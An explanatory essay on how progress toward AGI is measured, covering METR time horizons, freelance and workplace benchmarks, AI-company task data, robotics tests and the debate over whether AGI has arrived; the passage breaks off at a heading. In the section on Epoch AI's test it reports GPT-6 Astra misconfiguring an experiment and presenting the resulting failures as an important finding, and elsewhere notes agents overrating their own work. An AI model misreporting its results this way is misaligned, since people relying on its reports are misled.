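METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure to about 12 after correcting a statistical mistake in March. Joel Becker, who works at METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. The interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to tell whether Opus 4.6 was well ahead of the trend or slightly behind it.

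In May, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of what METR's task suite can measure. When METR added the model to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The figure is therefore good evidence that the model could do most of the suite's tasks, but it doesn't reliably show how long a task the model could complete.

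The suite has few long tasks because they are hard to make. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

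Agents may already have been capable of more than the estimates suggested. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member points to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and ported a very large game, each of which would take one person weeks or months. The tasks were unusually well specified and the results had faults, but the results were still better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. The staff member no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour software tasks by the end of 2026.

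Some people have estimated the horizons of newer models indirectly, from their scores on capability indexes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam also reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who used a similar internal Anthropic index to conclude that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These estimates assume that the old relation between index scores and horizons holds in a range where nobody has checked it. Naam argues that they greatly overstate what AI can do at work, since the 80% horizon for internal research tasks is only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

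The human times are another source of uncertainty. METR's analysis treats each one as exact, although some come from a few attempts and some are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the times were wrong by as much as individual testers typically differ, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

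The doubling times, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The growth rate is therefore better established than any one model's horizon. But ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If the more skilled testers did the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

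### Two horizons for one model

Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar, and that a test requiring only that much doesn't address reliability, which has been the main problem with generative AI. METR also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter. It doesn't report 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

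In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how the horizons are related. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then halves with each further horizon, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The agent succeeds at half of the tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon (h), a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. The task length at which it succeeds with probability P is h × log₂(1/P), so its 80% horizon is about 0.32h and its 99% horizon is about h/70.

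Ord's model predicts that a system's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that would be just under four hours, but METR's estimate was about 70 minutes, a ratio of 0.10. Other recent models also fall short of the prediction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 50% and 80% horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes on the older suite, a ratio of 0.18. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, a ratio of 0.09. GPT-3.5 was much closer to Ord's figure, with horizons of 36 and 10 seconds, a ratio of 0.28.

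The table shows what the difference means for a model with a 12-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's type of curve with β = 0.6, which reproduces the 70-minute figure.

| Length of task | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 30% |

On the logistic curve, the model fails more of the short tasks than a constant failure rate would produce, and fewer of the long ones. (The 48-hour row is only an extrapolation, since the suite has no tasks that long.)

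One likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an AI. Suppose half of all tasks suit a model well, with a horizon of 100 hours, and the other half suit it badly, with a horizon of one hour. Even if Ord's model holds exactly within each half, the combined set of tasks has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. GPT-5's results show this kind of split. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

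The failure rate may also fall as a task goes on. An agent that misunderstands the instructions fails from the start, while one that starts well may notice and fix its later mistakes. From the horizons alone, we can't distinguish this effect from differences between tasks.

If an agent with a 50% success rate failed at random, running it five times would produce at least one success 97% of the time, which would be very useful wherever someone could recognise the good result. But if the agent always fails at certain tasks, retrying them achieves nothing, and its user needs to know in advance which tasks those are.

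The low ratios may also result partly from how the curve is fitted. A logistic curve has to be symmetrical around the 50% point on a logarithmic scale, so successes on very long tasks can flatten it and pull down the 80% horizon. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) instead assumed only that success doesn't rise as tasks get longer, and estimated Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours. That is more than three times METR's estimate and not far from Ord's prediction. This is only one person's reanalysis, but it is a reason not to read much into the exact ratio.

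People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed success rate may not be the right standard for human-level performance. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Comparing models with people is sensible, but this measure is fragile because it depends on where the success-rate curves for the model and the testers cross. When the curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either can move the crossing point a long way.

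### Software tasks and everything else

The first time horizon results led many people to conclude that AGI was about five years away. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the tasks came mostly from software and related fields, where AI was already strong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, could often do 50 minutes' worth of programming but almost never solved the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which take people a few minutes. Models have since mastered those puzzles, but a horizon measured on one kind of task still may not hold for another.

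METR largely agrees. It looked at time horizons in other domains and found similar exponential growth but very different lengths. Across all economically valuable tasks, it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon were 16 hours in software and a thousand times shorter in another domain, it would be about one minute there. A single horizon could not then describe how general the model is, just as an average could not summarise GPT-5's ten cognitive scores. Growth rates may also differ between domains. Second Thoughts compares this to manufacturing, where transistors and wind turbines both get cheaper as more are made, but the price of transistors falls much faster.

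Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most work. The instructions are unambiguous, a program can grade the answers, and nobody has to consult a colleague. METR rated the longer tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", the features of real work that benchmarks usually leave out. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that agents also did substantially worse when graded on the quality of the whole result, not just on whether it passed automatic tests.

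METR's human times also come from testers who start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might finish far sooner. Naam cites an estimate that the difference could be as much as tenfold, in which case an "eight-hour task" might take an experienced employee less than an hour. METR gives the testers' lack of background knowledge as one reason why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a professional's full day of work.

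The time horizon is still better evidence about the gap than an exam result, because it tests whether a system can complete work with many dependent steps and puts models from 2019 and 2026 on the same scale. Its growth shows that AI systems have become far better at long, well-defined technical tasks. Reading it as a measure of general intelligence requires a further assumption, which METR rejects.

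### New measures in 2026

METR has begun to use other measures alongside the time horizon. In July it introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. The test is harder to saturate than a pass-or-fail test because it measures the amount of improvement.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Using interviews and an AI model's estimates, METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and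 Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

That is a modest result for models released when time horizons on software tasks had already passed 12 hours. Most of the human contributors' time went into ideas that failed, which METR's ordinary tasks hardly test. However, the cost of the human work is very uncertain, and a single contest can't represent research as a whole.

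METR's update of 20 November addresses the shortage of long tasks and the lack of open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original. The exponential trend continued on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

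Models did less well when the work called for judgement. In one test, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, whereas there is no such quick check for whether a research direction is good.

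The reported results for designing evaluations are not entirely consistent. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The change in grade is more informative than the overall verdict because it shows that models are improving at this work too. It doesn't show how quickly, since no one could calculate a doubling time from a few grades given by human judges. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

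## How systems perform at actual work

METR's tasks resemble work, but nobody outside the test needed the results. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Researchers would have to decide what to count before they could check whether systems meet this definition, even though it sounds easier to check than one based on intelligence.

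Measures of AI performance at work could count tasks or whole jobs, and the two can give opposite answers. If every job consists of ten tasks and a system outperforms people at nine of them, it beats people at 90% of tasks but can't take over a single job. How many people employers still need then depends on the tenth task. If it is phoning a supplier once a week, one person could make the calls that dozens used to make. If it is deciding what the other nine tasks should achieve, the employer may need nearly as many people as before.

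OpenAI's definition doesn't exclude physical work, so taken literally it includes cleaning, cooking and building houses. Many people use a narrower version. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks only whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

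Researchers also have to choose how to weight different kinds of work. If they weight it by pay, an hour of a surgeon's time counts for more than an hour of a cleaner's. The weights shift as AI improves, because once software can do a task for a few cents, people spend less on it and it makes up a smaller share of valuable work. A system could keep improving and still do badly at whatever work remains valuable. No existing test handles all of these problems, but several cover part of the definition.

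### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that professional freelancers have completed. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built it at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, 358 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork supplied 550 projects, and 240 of these passed checks for completeness and quality. They include architectural plans, 3D models, animations, audio editing and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files, the freelancer's finished work, and a record of its time and cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

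An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote, with no partial credit.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Amateurish quality was the most common problem, affecting 46% of failed projects. 36% were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped too early, and some agents handed in corrupt or empty files.

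Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. (The center's newsletter *AISN #76* put Fable 5 at 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) Anthropic has since reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Better models account for only part of the increase. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, partly because its tokens cost more. The testers also gave the newer models a desktop with over 30 professional applications and added a second agent that criticises each piece of work as a demanding client would. The second agent helped because agents tend to overrate their own work. For a customer, such improvements are as good as a better model, and $150 is still less than the median project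 originally cost. But a forecast that extrapolates the scores will overstate progress in the models if it attributes the whole rise to them.

Scores also depend on whether a person or an AI judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, where it matched the human verdicts. But it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. In one project, the client had asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in the right program, which is the kind of computer use that is difficult for AI agents. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is therefore comparable with the earlier scores only if people judged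 its work to the same standard.

The index also tests whether time horizons apply outside software. They don't apply here, because the models' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. The models still can't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

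Even a system that scored 100% would not meet OpenAI's definition, because the index leaves out physical labour, work that involves talking to the client, and work whose success takes a long time to judge. The projects also come with a clear brief and the relevant information already selected, whereas in many jobs the difficult part is working out what the brief should be. But 3D modelling, video and design make up a far larger share of the index than of the economy, so a low score may understate how useful a model would be in an ordinary office.

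### Why other tests of work give higher scores

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, includes tasks from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the US economy. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on about 71% of the tasks. Scale Labs lists the same model at 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

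The most likely explanation for the difference is the kind of product each test requires. GDPval mostly requires documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce by writing text or code. Many freelance projects require the model to work in visual software and notice when something looks wrong. They can also involve many files that must be consistent, and agents have failed projects because a house's design differed from one view to the next. Both tests use human judges and a professional's work as the standard, so neither of these explains the difference. Project length probably doesn't either, since longer freelance projects are no harder for the models.

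OpenAI has since developed a harder internal version, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 1,000 tasks in 55 fields of non-physical work, developed with over 250 industry experts. A program scores each result from 0 to 1, and only a 1 is a full pass (*AgentTime*, 2026). Overall scores depend heavily on whether partial credit counts. An agent that did 90% of every task correctly would score 90 with partial credit and zero on full passes. OpenAI reported a score of 53.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5, apparently using partial credit. On the hardest tier, the systems tested in the original paper fully passed less than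 1% of tasks on average.

Which rule is better depends on how useful the work is when part of it is missing or wrong. An employer can easily use a report that lacks its last chapter, but a set of accounts with one wrong figure may be of little use, because finding the mistake means checking everything.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think GDPval and Agents' Last Exam cover the wrong fields. Both benchmarks choose fields by share of GDP or from the US government's list of occupations. Kan and colleagues expect AI's impact to be concentrated in a few fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, so their own benchmark covers only those. This is sensible for an investor who wants to know where the best models will earn money. But a test of OpenAI's definition needs a sample that represents all valuable work, because results from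 the most promising fields can't show how systems perform at "most" of it.

### One employer's test

An employer that tests an AI system on the organisation's own work already knows what it would accept from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI did this in October. The organisation gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect from a member of staff. A score of 100% would mean that the model could take over the task.

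Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, with an average score of 65%, but Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it. The models may have earned many of their points on the easier items. They could suggest promising directions for research, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

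The systems did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, while a human designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. This mistake is harder to notice than a cluttered chart, and a reader could easily believe the false finding. Someone would have to check the whole experiment to catch it, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

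*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers these two newer models and four others. None met the employee standard.

These are only a few tasks at one research organisation, and the test misses some of the progress. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If the organisation keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining ones will always show a gap, and the number of removed tasks would be a better sign of progress than the average score. In February, for Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, researcher Anson Ho had AI agents attempt a selection of Ho's own tasks, and they failed at all of them.

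### Records from inside the AI companies

AI companies have a much larger sample of actual work, because their researchers delegate tasks to agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures the results. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and decides whether the agent succeeded. The company leaves out tasks whose outcome is unclear.

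The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks that agents attempted on their own. Fitting METR's logistic curve to these rates gives estimated time horizons, with each rate placed at the middle of its range of task lengths on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
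| Estimated 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

With only two success rates per month, the estimates are rough, especially for the 80% horizons, which lie far below two hours. Even so, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend since 2023, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones, as one would expect if they fail at many tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.

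Success depends heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that from August to October they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. The low figure for code shows that AI's ability is uneven even in software, usually considered its strongest field.

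In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the success rates only because OpenAI claimed that the system can complete such tasks, not that it usually does.

### How large is the gap factor?

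A gap factor is the ratio of a time horizon measured on a benchmark to one measured in actual work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates it from OpenAI's data and from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the horizon in actual work is 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons estimated from benchmarks are roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon in actual work grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

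The direction of this result is convincing. AI research is mostly technical work of the kind METR's tasks imitate, so unfamiliar subject matter can't explain the difference. The size of the factor is much less certain.

The benchmark horizons in these ratios are estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The latest 80% horizon on METR's chart, as Naam reproduces it, is four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. At 50% success, the model's horizon is about 16 hours, only seven times the 2.2 hours in the table. Both ratios compare a model from early 2026 with the agents OpenAI used in October, so they are probably too low. But they show that the ratio depends a good deal on the success rate and on how much of the benchmark horizon is extrapolated.

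The two sides may also measure human time differently. OpenAI's and Google's estimates may refer to the working time of experts, who might be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If so, a task estimated at 16 minutes could take a tester 160 minutes, and the factors would shrink from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Naam replies correctly that the gaps are far more than tenfold, but other differences between the measurements could account for most of what remains.

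Researchers also make vague or impossible requests, and sometimes the agent's tools break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and found that the conclusions changed little. Still, high success rates are very sensitive to such problems. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and an agent with any other weakness would have no 80% horizon. Allowing for every vague request would overcorrect, because interpreting vague requests is part of a researcher's job.

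The success rates are also hard to interpret because researchers decide which tasks to delegate. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level tasks. If these tasks are also harder in other ways, the success rates understate the agents' progress. But researchers also learn what agents do badly and may stop asking for it, which would raise the success rates without any improvement in the models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. High-level planning is still a tiny share of what the agents produce, so the success rates provide little evidence of how well they do it.

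Agents often needed help to succeed. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's success rates also lack a human comparison. A capable engineer who received the same short message from a busy colleague would sometimes fail too, and it is hard to say how far 46% is from human performance without knowing how often.

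An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if it is quick and its failures are easy to spot. In an internal survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. But usefulness alone does not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires a highly autonomous system.

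A gap factor from about 3 to about 40 is defensible, depending on the choice of success rate, benchmark estimate and correction for expert speed. The factor applies only to research at AI companies. The freelance projects don't yield a gap factor, because success on them doesn't fall as they get longer.

### Physical work

Language models have recently begun to control robots, usually by writing code that directs their movements. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It also did better than most AI systems built specially to control robots, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Google's model practised in a simulation it had built itself so that a four-legged robot with an arm could step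 on a bin's pedal and throw away soda cans.

A harder test appeared on 25 November. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit, and fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

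All nine models could steer the robot through a warehouse without moving any packages, and Astra could play a toy piano. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. The main problem was grasping. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

Some of this weakness lies in the robots and their control software. Laurente-Ticong also describes a separate experiment in which Robocurve had Astra use real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. When Robocurve let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded every time, in a median of four minutes and at an average computing cost of $12.72 per attempt.

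## Whether AGI is already here

A system that can't load a dishwasher may still be AGI if the definition covers only cognitive tasks. Some researchers and executives believe that AGI already exists. The best-known academic argument for this view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego wrote it, and their fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science.

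### The argument in Nature

Johnson summarises the argument for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes parts of it. It has five premises:

1. General intelligence consists of breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, with enough depth, meaning strong performance within them.
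2. No person has every ability or never makes mistakes, so general intelligence can't require universal mastery or perfection.
3. It doesn't require a body, independent goals or a human way of learning either.
4. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, so they should judge machines in the same way.
5. By that standard, current language models have the breadth and the depth.

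Chen and colleagues use a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They say that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but that some cases are clear, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates. But their first premise doesn't show that a system meets this definition, because a system could be strong in all five domains and still fail at many tasks within each.

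The second premise means that a machine need not know everything to count as AGI, but it allows only for the kinds of gaps that people have. A surgeon may be unable to read music, but she still remembers last week's conversations and gets better at her job with practice. Language models lack some abilities that nearly every adult has.

David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compares these gaps to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory but in his view doesn't stop someone from being generally intelligent. This is a fair defence of the claim that the models are intelligent, but it gives less support to the claim that they match people across most cognitive tasks, because someone who can't form new memories would need help with most jobs.

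Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't need a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary alien that talks to us by radio. Daniel Story, another commenter, objects that they define AGI by what humans can do, yet call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, a system without a body fails part of their definition. But most definitions of AGI leave out physical work, and under those AGI doesn't require a body. Will Conner suggests that intelligence instead needs feedback from its surroundings. Today's agents get some of that from the computers and games they operate.

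Critics also point out that models need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of a finished skill, but an employer may need someone who can learn a new system in a few days, and Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning.

Greg Brockman offers a better defence in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He considers it a detail whether a model stores memories in its parameters or on a scratchpad, as long as the system learns from its users and adapts to their needs. He also says scratchpads have worked surprisingly well. If he is right, the objection applies mainly to skills like Patel's example of playing the saxophone.

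The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the fourth premise by imagining a look-up table that contains a good reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. It would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considers its size irrelevant. If an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, behaviour alone doesn't prove intelligence, and we should also consider what we know about how the system works.

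That is a good argument about whether a machine is really intelligent. It matters less if AGI means matching people's performance, because then a machine's inner workings are relevant only for predicting how it will do on tasks nobody has tried yet.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the last premise into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier, which they don't think AGI requires, involves revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the leading models had already met the first two. Olympiad results are easy to document, but practical reasoning is harder to establish. Nine months later, newer models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

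### The reply

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* expands on a short response that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published in *Nature*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues mistake benchmark success for this competence. Benchmarks isolate narrow abilities, and developers can train their models on the tests or close imitations of them.

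Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI already referred to industrial and military work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that human-level AI should be able to do the tasks people get paid for. So economic definitions aren't just a recent attempt to weaken the term.

The point about novelty is also somewhat weaker than when the exchange began. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which shows that it can adapt to new situations, although only in short games with fixed rules.

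Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is a forecast, not an observation. They add that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, but firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, however capable it is. AI's failures on actual work assignments support their side more directly.

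Their deeper objection is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could do the same with new photographs, but this doesn't mean that pigeons can reason flexibly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues see a similar pattern in a comparison of how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hedge or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

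That difference is important, but it is a difference in behaviour, and a test that scored confidence would detect it. It is a reason to build better tests rather than to stop judging systems by what they do.

### A formula for general intelligence

Quattrociocchi and colleagues support their account of AGI with a formal definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the paper that explains it, defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". "Agent" here means anything that acts, including a person. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

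Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

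If there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A learner that earns half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third would score about 0.078, which is 80 times as much.

Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that only records which actions have led to rewards. Deep Blue can't exploit even a trivial pattern outside chess. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it.

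The formula expresses the idea that general intelligence means doing well in many different situations, including new ones. But it supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues less than they suggest. It depends only on behaviour, and Legg and Hutter explicitly disregard whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. It also has no threshold for human-level intelligence. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

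Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and, like Chollet's formula, depends on shortest programs that no general method can find. Ruling out a shorter program may require knowing whether it will ever finish running, which no procedure can determine in every case. Researchers can only estimate the score from a sample of environments, as Legg and Veness (2011) set out to do in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The ranking of agents can also depend on the programming language used to measure program length, although Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines.

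The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. One problem with this weighting is that describing an ordinary office, with its staff, files and customs, would take an enormous program, so the office would have practically no weight. An agent could then fail at every human job with almost no effect on its score.

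### Whether people are general

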